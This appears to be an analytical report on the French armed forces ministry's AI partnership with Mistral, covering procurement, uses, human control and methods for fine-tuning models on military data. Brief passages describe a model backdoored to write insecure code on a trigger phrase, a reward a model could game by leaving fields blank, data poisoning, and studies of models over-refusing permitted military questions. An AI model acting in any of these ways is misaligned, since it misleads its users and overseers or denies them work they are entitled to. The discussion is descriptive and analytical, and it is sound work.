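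Most closed models can't be run on an air-gapped network because their developers keep the weights, though Google's disconnected systems are an exception. Open-weight models from American and Chinese companies are more practical alternatives, and AMIAD could compare them with Mistral's on the same test questions. A Chinese model on an isolated machine couldn't send secrets to Beijing, but its developer could have trained it to misbehave in rare circumstances, for example by writing insecure code when a request contains a certain phrase. An ordinary capability test would probably miss this.

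The ministry's own delays may matter as much as its choice of supplier. Suppose Mistral reaches a given level of ability $g$ months after the best developer, that accreditation and installation take $a$ months, and that the ministry replaces its model every $T$ months. On average, the model in use then trails the best one by

$$g + a + \frac{T}{2}$$

months. With invented values of six, four and twelve, the total is 16 months, of which only six come from choosing Mistral. An American model on the same network would still be ten months behind. Faster purchasing could reduce the total a little, but the security checks would remain.

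An officer who reads a routine letter before sending it will have to make a few more corrections if the model is somewhat weaker. Small differences between models matter much more when a model carries out a long task by itself. If a model gets each step right 98 per cent of the time and errors are independent, it completes 20 steps without a mistake with probability $0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$. At 95 per cent, the probability falls to $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$.

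The gap matters most against an opponent, because an attacker with a better model may find a flaw in French software before the defenders do, however well the French model performs on its own tests. The ministry could reasonably use a foreign model to search public code for flaws while keeping classified code on its own machines. It would have to be ready to lose access to that model at short notice, as Anthropic's customers did in June.

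### Relying on one French supplier

Mistral says its approach ensures that customers are never locked into one vendor's "roadmap, pricing or availability". This is largely true of models whose weights it publishes, but less true of what the ministry builds around a model. Staff learn how the model behaves, engineers connect it to databases, and security officers approve a particular configuration. If the ministry changed supplier, it would have to pay for much of this again, along with the fine-tuning.

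The ministry also has limited financial influence over Mistral. It plans to spend more than €2 billion on defence AI by 2030, including on Asgard, according to the record of Rondepierre's hearing at the Assemblée nationale. Mistral raised €3 billion in one round and has more than 125 large corporate customers. Mistral can probably survive without the ministry's orders, which makes it a safer supplier but gives it less reason to change its plans to suit the ministry.

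AMIAD could reduce its dependence on Mistral by keeping a second model installed and testing it regularly. The contract could also let the ministry keep the weights permanently, require Mistral to deposit its source code with a third party in case the company fails, and give the ministry new rights if somebody buys Mistral. Neither party has said whether the agreement contains such terms. Neither has described it as exclusive, so the ministry may be free to buy from Mistral's competitors.

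The Direction générale de l'armement, the ministry's arms procurement agency, is trying to make suppliers easier to replace across its contracts. Under its head, Patrick Pailloux, it has begun a large revision of its contract clauses to require open architectures that can incorporate AI from start-ups and AMIAD, according to La Lettre's *Les armées durcissent les règles d'accès à leurs marchés* (2026). In an open architecture, the manufacturer documents how the parts of a system exchange data, so that another company can supply one of them.

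For example, a drone that searches for vehicles might pass camera images to a detection model, which returns a list of objects with their positions. If the manufacturer has documented the input and output formats and the contract permits changes, AMIAD can replace the model with its own. With a closed design, it would need the manufacturer's help, and the manufacturer could charge whatever it wanted. Clauses that require this documentation and permit changes could also help Mistral get its models into equipment made by large arms companies, and help the ministry remove them later.

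Replacement will still take work, even with open interfaces. A new detection model may confuse tractors with armoured vehicles in conditions that the old one handled well, so the ministry would have to repeat its tests. Manufacturers will also want to know who is responsible if a drone misidentifies a target after AMIAD has changed its software.

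## What "operational and administrative needs" covers

Administrative use covers work that any large employer does, such as drafting contracts, managing personnel files and keeping maintenance records. Operational use supports military missions through intelligence, planning and command. Mistral's statement mentioned only operational needs, but the ministry clearly has both.

The ministry's categories don't separate operational from administrative needs as neatly as the phrase suggests. *Innovation : AMIAD, une agence clé pour l’IA de défense* (2026), a ministry text republished by AASSDN, includes cybersecurity, help with rapid decisions and intelligence in AI for operations. Rondepierre also included logistics when he addressed the Assemblée nationale in January 2025, so a record of broken gearboxes could count as either operational or administrative.

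AMIAD doesn't divide its engineers between operational and administrative work either. The Ministère des Armées' job notice *Ingénieur IA spécialisé en modèles de fondation*, for the team that builds large general-purpose models, lists the agency's fields as weapon systems, operations, intelligence, command, support and administration. The team works with text, computer code, speech, underwater sound, and infrared and radar images.

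### One summariser in two offices

The same software, with the same weights, could condense forty reports into half a page for a supply office or for a targeting staff, which prepares lists of what the forces may strike. In the supply office, the reports would be about trucks waiting for parts, and an official would use the summary to decide what to order. For the targeting staff, the reports would be about a warehouse, and an officer would use the summary to decide whether to recommend an attack.

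Leaving one sentence out of a summary can do more harm in operational work than in administrative work, and the error can be harder to catch. If the supply office misses a request for a gearbox, a truck stays in the garage and someone calls to complain. But nobody may notice that the targeting staff missed a report of families moving into a target warehouse until after the strike.

The expected harm from such omissions is roughly

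$$H = n\,p\,(1-d)\,c,$$

where $n$ is the number of summaries, $p$ the chance that one omits something important, $d$ the chance that a person catches the omission in time, and $c$ the harm if nobody does. A test of the model estimates only $p$. The other values depend on the office. With invented values of 500 summaries, $p = 0.02$ and $d = 0.9$, one omission gets through. That may be tolerable for gearboxes and intolerable for warehouses.

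A better model doesn't necessarily reduce the harm, because people check a reliable machine less carefully. If $p$ falls to 0.01 and $d$ to 0.8, one omission still gets through. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, told the Assemblée nationale in May 2026 that people tend to be a little lazy and think less as the machine does more for them. About ten designers at Mistral work on how people interact with its systems, including how to keep users informed and alert.

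French researchers are already developing a method for both kinds of work. In *ASTRID*, Brodie of Brodie describes a project by Thales and a CEA laboratory that will produce summaries to speed up the writing of briefings. In command and control, the same method will update the situation map with data from the field and highlight departures from the plan.

Even the supply office's records can become operationally important. One broken gearbox is a maintenance matter, but a summary of every broken gearbox in a brigade shows how many vehicles could leave tomorrow. When deciding how carefully to test or protect a tool, the ministry would therefore do better to consider who acts on its answers, how quickly, and whether they can undo the action than whether the office using it is classed as administrative or operational.

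### GenIAl, the ministry's assistant

The ministry's chatbot, announced as Génial and now called GenIAl.intradef, is the best-documented use of language models in the French forces. The ministry began opening it to staff in December 2024, after a trial of several months. The press release, Ministère des Armées (2025), describes it as available to all civilian and military staff, with the rollout still in progress. The chatbot answers questions, helps with drafting, summarises and translates documents, transcribes recordings, and extracts text from images.

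According to the Ministère des Armées' *GenIAl.intradef* (2025), a team in the ministry's general secretariat for administration had been developing the platform since 2022. AMIAD produced a model "coloured" for the ministry, meaning that it handles the ministry's vocabulary better. The assistant runs on Intradef, the ministry's internal network, using a cloud and processors installed there.

Neither description names the model AMIAD started from, gives a number of users, or mentions Mistral. The framework agreement can't have created GenIAl, because its rollout began a year earlier. AMIAD could have started from weights Mistral had published, but that is a guess. The agreement could also let the ministry switch to a newer Mistral model while keeping the same interface, and most users might not notice.

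GenIAl is an office tool that also serves military headquarters. Olivier Aguillon, who runs an AI laboratory at the armed forces staff, said in the press release that the aim was to use the time saved for the critical steps of staff work, which need more thought. The ministry also plans to let its specialised programs call GenIAl directly. A summary could then go straight into another system, and the ministry would have to decide whether a person reads it first.

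### The same work in the civil service

The state has published more about the civil service's experiments with Mistral. Under the economy ministry's *Convention de délégation de gestion*, signed in November 2025, the ministry joined a test of Mistral's unpublished models. DINUM, the state's digital directorate, ran the test, which was due to last until June 2026. The document specifies Mistral Medium 3 or a later version, on dedicated machines with SecNumCloud protection from the French host Outscale, and caps the ministry's contribution at €129,849.19. The planned services were a chat assistant and possibly text extraction, transcription and help with coding, which is close to GenIAl's list.

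DINUM's *L'Assistant IA* reports more than half a million messages and 150,000 uploaded documents from 10,000 users in the assistant's first six months. That averages about 50 messages per user, or two a week. Some people presumably used it daily and many hardly used it, so even a published user count for GenIAl would not show how much the forces rely on it.

According to Mistral AI's *French Ministry of Digital Transition* (2026), the eventual aim is to give all 5.7 million French public servants access. Mensch told the deputies in May that Mistral did a lot with the armed forces ministry, but had no deployment in French central administration on the scale of its work for Luxembourg's government. He estimated that French public orders made up about 10 per cent of the company's software revenue. The government extended its AI tools to all state employees in June, so the gap with Luxembourg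 has probably narrowed.

Soldiers and civil servants need much the same product for drafting and summarising. The larger differences are in how it is hosted, how sensitive the documents are, and how much the public can find out.

### Contracts, ships and robots

Thierry's interview with Alain Droniou, AMIAD's technical deputy director, is the main account of what the Mistral partnership is for. Thierry lists three uses: drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions, and the robotic unit Pendragon.

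Drafting contracts is administrative work. A model might propose a clause on late deliveries, for example, and an official would check it against procurement law. But the documents can contain the range, quantity and delivery date of a weapon. Those details would be useful to a foreign intelligence service, so an administrative tool that handles them can need the same protection as an operational one.

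Naval mission planning is operational, but it could mean anything from calculating fuel and port calls to choosing where a frigate should wait for a submarine. An ordinary program can fairly easily catch a mistake in the fuel calculation, but there may be no correct answer to check the frigate's position against.

According to Thierry's summary, Mistral's AI helps to *piloter* the Pendragon unit. The French verb can mean steering a machine or managing an organisation, so the language model may control each robot's movements or turn a commander's sentence into a list of tasks for several robots. The partnership's research on robotics and embedded models is compatible with both. Assigning tasks is more likely, because language models are usually too slow for split-second control, but a smaller model on board could control some movements.

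Mistral and the ministry also work together on images. Rondepierre told the deputies in January 2025 that few of Mistral's other customers worked on satellite or hyperspectral images. Hyperspectral images record many narrow bands of light, which can help distinguish materials that look alike. He presented the work as a fair exchange, in which the ministry gets Mistral's expertise and the company gains unusual experience that it can show to other customers. He didn't want to turn Mistral into a defence company, because that would distract it from its main business.

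### Arcadia and the failed bid in Brussels

Arcadia is a project for a command-and-control system, which helps headquarters follow events, compare options and send orders. La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) names Mistral, Thales and the engine and electronics maker Safran among the companies involved. It reports that France failed to get European funding for the project in October. The successful bids each brought together about ten companies from several countries, and Arcadia was, for the time being, considered too French.

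The reason for the refusal is awkward for a policy of sovereignty, because the national team that Paris favours hurt the bid in Brussels. France could pay for Arcadia itself, or find foreign partners and bid again. Partners would bring money and perhaps customers, but they would also want access to the design and a say in it. Thierry still listed the project among the forces' AI work two weeks after the refusal.

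Officers in training already use similar tools. *Adieu les PPT, bonjour l'IA* (Leroy, 2026) describes courses at a command academy run by DCI, a French military training company. Students use AI to process orders, analyse terrain and the enemy's forces, study satellite images, and compare possible manoeuvres. The tools come from Comand AI, Thales, Airbus, LVCim and Safran.AI. Mistral isn't on the list, so AI in a French command post isn't necessarily Mistral's.

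Mensch told the deputies that AI was now a core part of armies' operations centres, where it supports battlefield decisions and intelligence. He was speaking about armies in general and did not say that the AI was Mistral's.

The table gives the stage of each use and applies the ministry's June 2026 definition of defence AI, which covers only AI in systems for using or suppressing force.

| Use | Stage | Mistral's part | Defence AI under the June definition? |
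|---|---|---|---|
| GenIAl | Deployed | None confirmed | No |
| Drafting arms contracts | Reported use; stage unconfirmed | Reported by Thierry | No |
| Naval mission planning | Reported use; stage unconfirmed | Reported by Thierry | Depends on its link to combat systems |
| Satellite images | Joint work by January 2025; stage unconfirmed | Described by Rondepierre | Depends on the use |
| Pendragon | In trial | Reported by Thierry; exact role unclear | Yes |
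| Arcadia | Planned | Among the companies involved | Probably |

### Which uses are "defence AI"

At an exercise on the Larzac plateau, the army showed an anti-drone gun that helps the soldier aim. The gun clearly meets the June definition, as does a robotic combat unit.

Arcadia is harder to classify because it is a command system, not a weapon. But it carries the decisions that lead to firing, and Vautrin included the conduct of operations among the purposes of the June decision, according to the Ministère des Armées release. On balance, it probably falls within the definition. AMIAD's tools for the cyber command are less certain. Rondepierre said they detect faked images, video and sound in foreign influence campaigns and help prepare a response. That is an operation in the ministry's sense, but a reply on social media is hard to call a use of force.

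The summariser for the targeting staff shows a weakness in the definition. If the program is part of the targeting system, it is defence AI. If an officer pastes the same forty reports into a separate office assistant, that assistant is not defence AI on a literal reading, although the omission about the families would be just as deadly. The definition works reasonably well for deciding which purchases to speed up, but not for deciding which tools need the most careful checking, because it would leave out the office assistant.

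### Who limits what the models may do

French policy leaves the decision to use force with military commanders. In 2021 the ministry's ethics committee opposed fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted weapons with some autonomy under human command. Rondepierre told the deputies that AMIAD does not write the ministry's ethical rules, and that nobody in the ministry would accept a tool that commanders could not control.

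He said a commander can exercise that control over a drone by approving each shot, or by giving the machine clear orders beforehand about the conditions in which it may fire. He had the second method in mind for places where jamming cuts the radio link and nobody can approve the shot. In both cases, he said, the commander remains responsible.

The second method depends heavily on the machine's ability to recognise those conditions. An order to fire only on armoured vehicles inside a given square kilometre is a real human decision, but it protects an ambulance only if the drone can distinguish it from an armoured vehicle. Rondepierre thought that existing legal reviews of weapons could be applied to AI, although they would have to require different evidence.

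These principles suit weapons better than text. An officer who approves a strike after reading only a half-page summary has made the decision, so the formal requirement of human control is met, even though the model determined which facts the officer saw. A useful rule for tools that summarise reports would probably have to cover how the reports are read as well as how the strike is approved, for instance by requiring a second person to check the originals first.

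Mistral doesn't intend to set limits of its own. Philippe Latombe asked Mensch under oath what ethical limits the company had adopted in defence, mentioning Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Mensch replied that Mistral claims no say over the ministry's final use of its products. He said the company explains how reliable they are and the army decides how to use them, with a democratic legitimacy that a company lacks. He named no forbidden use and did not rule out surveillance. He also called AI in autonomous systems indispensable to conventional deterrence, citing Russia's heavy use of it in drones.

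His argument is strong. Few voters would want a start-up's managers to choose which missions the French navy may plan, and a supplier's veto is one of the dependencies the ministry is trying to avoid. But democratic legitimacy also requires that elected representatives can find out what the forces do with the models, and the contract and most of the uses are unpublished. Rondepierre partly addressed this when he told the deputies that he could show them evidence of the ethical checks for any system they asked about.

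The argument is weaker abroad, because French voters have no control over foreign governments, and Mensch said that Mistral also works with France's allies. He pointed to export controls, which apply because the technology has both civilian and military uses. These let the French state decide who may buy the technology, but they are an imprecise way to control how a buyer uses it years later.

The contract could still exclude some purposes, either in its general terms or in individual orders. Such a clause would be hard for Mistral to enforce because it can't see what an officer types on the ministry's isolated machine. It would need a right to inspect, or a whistleblower, to learn of a breach. Microsoft, by contrast, could disable an Israeli unit's services because they ran on its own cloud.

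European law adds little, because the EU's AI Act, which regulates civilian AI by use, exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

Most of the checking therefore falls to the ministry. AMIAD builds and buys the systems and also gives the ethics committee technical expertise. The agency knows the systems better than anyone else in the ministry, but has an interest in seeing them used.

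## How a model is fine-tuned on defence data

Mistral said it would fine-tune its models on defence data, but neither the company nor the ministry has published a method. Fine-tuning techniques are publicly known, and several teams have reported how well they worked on military text.

Suppose a mechanic types a note about an army truck: "Truck 14. BV stiff in 3rd, oil under housing. HS since Tues. Part ordered." In French, BV can stand for *boîte de vitesses* (gearbox) and HS for *hors service* (out of order). The maintenance office wants the note as a standard form:

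| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | Truck 14 |
| Assembly | Gearbox |
| Fault | Stiff in third gear; oil under housing |
| Availability | Out of service |
| Since | 3 November 2026 |
| Part | Ordered; number not stated |

The note and the form are invented, and nothing in them is secret.

### Where a general model falls short

BV can also mean *bureau de vote* (polling station), and HS can mean *heures supplémentaires* (overtime). A good general model would probably guess the right meanings from the words "truck" and "oil", but it would do worse with an abbreviation that only one regiment uses. It might also write a paragraph when the office's database needs six fields, or make up a part number when the mechanic didn't give one.

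*Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024) describes how US Army analysts used a small open model to summarise documents on classified networks during a large exercise in 2022. The model often did well, but it struggled with army jargon and technical descriptions of equipment. Ruiz and Sell later asked two chatbots, both built on the same Mistral model, how to keep an armoured brigade supplied with "Class III" and "Class V", the army's terms for fuel and ammunition. The general chatbot took them to mean consumables and repair parts, while the one trained on army documents interpreted them correctly.

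Doctrine, the official principles and terms that armed forces teach, also gives ordinary words narrow meanings. *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "dynamic target", which isn't a valid term in US doctrine because "dynamic" describes a way of targeting, not a type of target.

Newer general models handle published doctrine much better. GPT-5, without special military training, answered 92 per cent of Park and colleagues' multiple-choice questions correctly. The case for fine-tuning is therefore strongest for internal documents, such as workshop notes, that are not in any general model's training data.

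Some models also refuse to answer military questions, but estimates of how often vary widely. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) used 221 questions written by US Army veterans. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite refused 98.2 per cent of them, while DeepSeek R1 answered 66.7 per cent, the most of any of the 31 public models. In another military test, *ARMOR 2025* (2026), the highest refusal rate was 1.7 per cent. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of questions, since the veterans deliberately wrote ones that a model might treat as unsafe. A model could refuse a question about when troops may open fire but is unlikely to refuse to handle a note about a gearbox.

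Military fine-tuning doesn't necessarily make refusals less common. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused 97.0 per cent of the veterans' questions, and EdgeRunner 20B, a military version from the American company EdgeRunner AI, refused 96.7 per cent. The company's version of a 24-billion-weight Mistral model refused only 33.8 per cent, but FitzGerald and colleagues give no figure for the original, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning changed its refusal rate.

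### From raw documents to a tested model

Developers begin by choosing and cleaning the data. For the truck form, they would collect old notes and the forms that clerks made from them, delete duplicates, correct the clerks' mistakes, remove names, and check for examples planted to corrupt the model. They would also set some pairs aside for testing, preferably all the pairs from a few workshops rather than a random selection. Mechanics who work together tend to write alike, so a random split would make the test too easy.

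Park and colleagues, from two South Korean universities and the defence company Hanwha Systems, started with 8,119 public US military documents. They removed tables of contents, reference lists and near-duplicates. They then used language models to score 15,000 passages on how clean and militarily useful they were, and trained a smaller program to predict scores for the rest. Dropping the lowest-scoring 15 per cent left about 107 million word fragments. The resulting model answered 78.5 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 77.6 per cent without this filter. Dropping 30 per cent lowered accuracy to 76.4 per cent, so some of the lower-scoring text was useful.

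The next stage, continued pretraining, resumes the model's original training, now on ordinary text such as manuals and old reports. It minimises the same loss as before, so the text needs no labels. After training on enough workshop logs, the model gives "stiff in 3rd" a higher probability after "BV". Training on the new text can overwrite useful patterns learned from the old, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Developers reduce it by mixing in some general text. Park and colleagues added about 10 million fragments of web text, and this stage took them about two hours on two Nvidia processors.

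Supervised fine-tuning uses pairs of inputs and correct outputs. If $x$ is the mechanic's note and $y_1,\dots,y_T$ are the fragments of the correct form, the loss for one pair is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

The sum covers only the form, so the model learns to complete forms rather than imitate mechanics' notes. If the model gives "gearbox" a probability of 0.1 in the assembly field, that fragment adds $-\log 0.1 \approx 2.3$ to the loss, compared with about 0.1 at a probability of 0.9. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the total loss over thousands of pairs.

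When real question-and-answer pairs are scarce, developers often have a larger model write them. Ruiz and Sell used Mixtral, a larger Mistral model, to turn army publications into about 500,000 questions and answers, and added 300,000 general ones. Generating pairs this way is much cheaper than paying officers to write them, but the smaller model trained on them can learn the larger one's mistakes.

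General examples also help during supervised fine-tuning. When Park and colleagues left them out, the model averaged 56.0 instead of 61.7 on general tests and scored 81.6 per cent instead of 85.1 on military multiple-choice questions.

The size of each training step also matters. In one set of experiments in *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) made the steps ten times larger and kept the other listed settings the same. On a general military test, the model trained with the smaller steps made 13 per cent more errors than their final version, and the one trained with the larger steps made 128 per cent more.

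Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same input, one better than the other. Both forms for Truck 14 might look fine, but the better one has "not stated" for the part number and the worse one has an invented number. A common method, direct preference optimisation, minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

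where $y^+$ is the better form, $y^-$ the worse one, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the model as it was before this stage. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the better form becomes more likely relative to the worse one, and $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to its earlier version.

Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score answers. The model fills in a form, a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring forms more likely. The program could easily check that all six fields are present, that the vehicle is in the register and that the date is not in the future. But if it only penalised wrong entries, the model could get a perfect score by writing "not stated" everywhere, so the program must also penalise omitted information.

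Finally, developers test the model on the forms they set aside. They should count errors separately for each field, because listing a broken truck as available does more harm than misspelling "housing". They should also give the same notes to the original model with carefully written instructions, since fine-tuning is only worthwhile if it beats that. Small differences need many forms to detect. With 400 forms and an accuracy of 95 per cent, the margin of error is about

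$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{400}} \approx 0.02,$$

or two percentage points, so this test could not reliably distinguish a 95 per cent model from a 96 per cent one.

### LoRA and the memory it saves

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. Much of a language model consists of large tables of weights called matrices. LoRA replaces a matrix $W$ with

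$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $B$ is tall and narrow, $A$ is short and wide, and $r$, the rank, is the narrow dimension they share. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the add-on. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. Usually $B$ starts as all zeros, so at first the model behaves exactly as it did before.

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, $B$ and $A$ have 4,096 × 16 numbers each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.78 per cent of the number in the full matrix. But the add-on can then change the matrix in only 16 independent directions. That is often plenty for teaching a model to fill in a form, but it may be too few for the model to learn the contents of a library of manuals.

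LoRA mainly saves memory. A common setup for full fine-tuning needs 16 bytes per weight: 2 for the weight, 2 for the direction in which to change it, 4 for a more precise copy, and 8 for running averages of earlier changes. A frozen weight needs only the 2 bytes that store the weight itself. The table shows the minimum memory needed for a model with 24 billion weights, assuming that LoRA trains 0.78 per cent as many numbers, or about 187 million.

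| Method | Original weights | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 48 GB | 336 GB | 384 GB |
| LoRA | 48 GB | 3 GB | 51 GB |
| LoRA with weights compressed to 4 bits | 12 GB | 3 GB | 15 GB |

The last row roughly describes QLoRA. Ruiz and Sell say it can fine-tune models with 70 billion weights on consumer graphics processors with little loss of quality.

Training needs more memory than the 16-byte rule gives, because the computer also stores intermediate results for the text it is processing. Park and colleagues fully fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights, for which the rule gives 128 gigabytes. They measured about 145 gigabytes on each of two processors during supervised fine-tuning, or 290 in total. At the same ratio, a 24-billion-weight model would need about 870 gigabytes. LoRA also needs room for intermediate results, so its total would be higher than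 the table shows.

Even 870 gigabytes would fit in one large server with eight such processors. For a model of this size, the ministry would therefore need Asgard more for its security than for its computing power. This does not apply to very large models.

LoRA could also help with the ministry's separate security levels. The add-on in this example takes less than half a gigabyte at 2 bytes per number. The ministry could install the same base model on several networks, with a maintenance add-on for the workshops and an intelligence add-on that always stays on a Secret machine. The intelligence add-on would need the same protection as its training documents, because a model can memorise parts of them.

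The published military results give little evidence of how well LoRA would work, because Park and colleagues updated all the weights, as did Ruiz and Sell.

### Fine-tuning, retrieval or a long prompt

If the maintenance office also wants the replacement part's catalogue number, a model fine-tuned on last year's catalogue might give last year's number, with no sign that anything had changed. A retrieval system would look it up. It divides manuals and catalogues into passages, finds the ones most similar to the question, and adds them to the model's input. It fails if the search misses the right passage, but updating it only requires replacing a document.

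The user can put the material directly into a long prompt, which might include instructions, a whole manual, or twenty old notes with their completed forms. This needs no training or search, but the model has to process the material with every request. If the twenty examples come to 6,000 word fragments and the office handles 10,000 notes a month, the model has to process 60 million extra fragments a month. When every request starts with the same text, software can save and reuse some of the work, though this takes up memory.

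| | Fine-tuning | Retrieval | Long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Good for common terms, unreliable for rare details | Exact text, if the search finds it | Exact text, if it fits |
| Style and format | Consistent after enough good examples | Little effect | Often good with a few examples |
| Updating | Another training run and more tests | Replace the document | Edit the prompt |
| Checking sources | No reliable link to a source | Can show the passage | Can point to the passage |

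A fine-tuned model can get facts wrong in ways that even experts miss. Ruiz and Sell asked theirs for the eight principles of sustainment, the army's term for supply and support, and credited it with "perfect recall". Seven were right, but the model listed "awareness" where the army's 2019 sustainment manual, ADP 4-0, has "integration". With retrieval, a reader could have compared the answer with the manual's list.

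Park and colleagues compared fine-tuning with retrieval. The untuned Qwen3-8B model answered 77.3 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, and 80.9 per cent with retrieval. The fine-tuned model scored 86.0 per cent and took 0.37 seconds per question, compared with 3.94 seconds with retrieval.

This comparison is limited evidence against retrieval because it doesn't show how retrieval performs when the search system contains the answer. To avoid giving away the answers, the researchers removed the passages behind the test questions from both the training data and the search system. That is a fair way to test general military knowledge, but a real maintenance office would put the relevant manual into its system.

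Fine-tuning is a good choice for a task that comes up constantly and has a stable format, like the truck form. Retrieval is better when facts change or an officer needs to check the source, and a long prompt suits rare tasks and early trials. The office should probably try the long prompt first, because there is little reason to fine-tune if a prompt with twenty examples already produces nearly perfect forms.

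Developers can also combine fine-tuning with retrieval, by fine-tuning the model to fill in the form and using retrieval for the part number. They can fine-tune both the search component and the model that writes the answer. *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Lawton, Samuel and colleagues, 2025) compares training them separately, together and in two phases. All the strategies improved the answers about equally, but the amount of computation they required differed considerably.

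### What published military models have achieved

Three published projects give some idea of what the ministry could expect.

| Model | Starting point | Test | Fine-tuned model | General model of similar size | Larger general model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACLM-v3 (2024) | Mistral 7B | 577 army exam questions | 69.9% | 60.8% (Mistral 7B Instruct) | 70.3% (Mixtral 8x7B) |
| EdgeRunner 20B (2025) | gpt-oss-20b | 5,000 general military questions | 5% fewer errors than GPT-5 | Not given | GPT-5; score withheld |
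| Salute-LLM (2026) | Qwen3-8B-Base | 973 multiple-choice questions | 86.0% | 77.3% (Qwen3-8B) | 92.2% (GPT-5) |

TRACLM is the US Army's family of models. Its third version clearly outperformed Mistral's general chatbot of the same size on the exam questions, but Llama 3, a newer general model of similar size, scored 72.9 per cent without any training on army data. Choosing a better starting model can therefore matter as much as fine-tuning.

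The exam questions came from the US Military Academy and from online study guides for a staff college. The general models' training data may well have included some of the study guides, which would inflate those models' scores. TRACLM had a different advantage on the other army tests, since they drew on military doctrine and it had been trained on doctrine.

EdgeRunner AI's result looks the most impressive, because a model small enough for a good laptop roughly matched GPT-5. The company trained EdgeRunner 20B on 1.6 million questions and answers drawn from military documents and websites, then compared it with GPT-5 on four tests at three levels of reasoning effort. It won three of the twelve comparisons, lost two and tied seven, but some of the ties are weak evidence that the models perform equally well. On the cybersecurity test, which had only 142 questions, it made 39 per cent more errors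 than GPT-5 at medium effort, with a standard error of 56 percentage points, so a real difference in either direction could easily have gone unnoticed.

The cybersecurity test was also the only one that an expert had written without AI help. EdgeRunner 20B's three wins were all on the other tests, which came from an adapted version of the pipeline that produced the training data. Former officers then checked the questions. The company removed the overlapping questions it found, but questions from the same pipeline can still resemble the training data in style and emphasis.

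The main results don't include gpt-oss-20b's scores on the military tests, so they can't show how much the fine-tuning helped. The company keeps the tests secret on national security grounds, though American service members and civil servants can ask to audit them.

Park and colleagues' results are easier to interpret because they report the score after each stage.

| Stage | Military multiple choice | General tests |
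|---|---|---|
| Original model | 72.0% | 64.0 |
| After continued pretraining | 78.5% | 63.0 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 85.1% | 61.1 |
| After preference training | 86.0% | 63.4 |

The general scores here are averages of the five tests that every version took. Park and colleagues report a higher final average, 64.7, but it includes a sixth test, of following instructions, which the original model did not take. On the five shared tests, the average fell by half a point, which is small compared with the 14-point gain on military questions. Much of that gain may come from the model learning to answer questions at all, since the original was not a chatbot. Compared with Qwen's own chatbot version, the gain was about nine points.

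Military fine-tuning can also do narrower damage. EdgeRunner 20B did about as well as gpt-oss-20b on six general tests, except that it made significantly more errors in school mathematics at low reasoning effort. An average score could hide that loss. An office that calculates fuel needs would notice it, though a maintenance office might never do so.

Park and colleagues also built their own test, using the same method that produced their training questions, but they did more outside checking than the other two teams. Five practitioners from a defence company reviewed 400 questions, and two people with defence experience graded answers to 100 open-ended questions. The graders gave the fine-tuned model 62.8 out of 100, against 55.4 for Qwen3-8B. Hanwha Systems has an interest in the result because it paid for most of the research and employs some of the researchers. However, the study found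 that GPT-5 was still clearly better than the fine-tuned model, which counts against any strong bias.

None of the three tests measured whether soldiers or clerks did their jobs better. Answering questions about doctrine is also different from turning a badly typed note into a correct form. For a French workshop assistant, the most useful evidence would be a test by maintenance staff who did not help build it, using notes from workshops whose data the developers never saw.

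### Mistral's tools for custom models

Mistral already sells this kind of work. Mistral AI's *Custom model training* advertises more than 100 custom models in production, for customers in finance, healthcare, manufacturing and the public sector. The company's main product for this work is Forge, launched in March 2026. eWeek's *Mistral Forge Gives Enterprises a New Way to Build Custom AI Models* lists services including training a new model on a chosen mixture of data, continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. These cover every training stage that the truck form might need, though it probably wouldn't need several of them.

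According to VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Forge to help companies build proprietary AI models*, Mistral earns money from licence fees, data pipelines and AI scientists who work inside the customer's organisation. This last service closely resembles the access to scientists and engineers that the French armed forces are due to receive.

VentureBeat also reports that Mistral helped design tests for a hedge fund, then used reinforcement learning to improve the model's scores on them. This is a sensible way to train a model for a specific job, but the same tests can't provide independent evidence that it works. If Mistral did this for the ministry, AMIAD would need separate tests that Mistral had not seen.

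Mistral's models can certainly run on a customer's own machines. Dell sells hardware for installing Mistral's platform on-premises, and Arthur Mensch has described deployment on customers' infrastructure as the core of the business, according to 24matins' *Mistral AI accélère sur l'IA d'entreprise et la souveraineté européenne* (2026). The models can very likely be trained there too. The financial firms in VentureBeat's account never expose their private programming languages to cloud AI services, so Mistral could hardly have trained models on those languages anywhere else. But a private data centre may still have an internet connection. Classified data would require Forge to work without any outside connection, even for licences and updates, and the financial firms' example doesn't show that it can.

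Buying Forge would make sense only for some of the ministry's work. Futurum Group's *Mistral Forge Takes Aim at RAG. But Who Actually Needs Custom Models?* argues that the early customers who benefit most, such as ASML and the European Space Agency, have well-organised data and the technical staff to manage a training programme. AMIAD has the staff, and had already adapted a model for GenIAl to the ministry's vocabulary. The data requirement may be harder to meet, since Rondepierre described the ministry's data as scattered across silos with different classifications.

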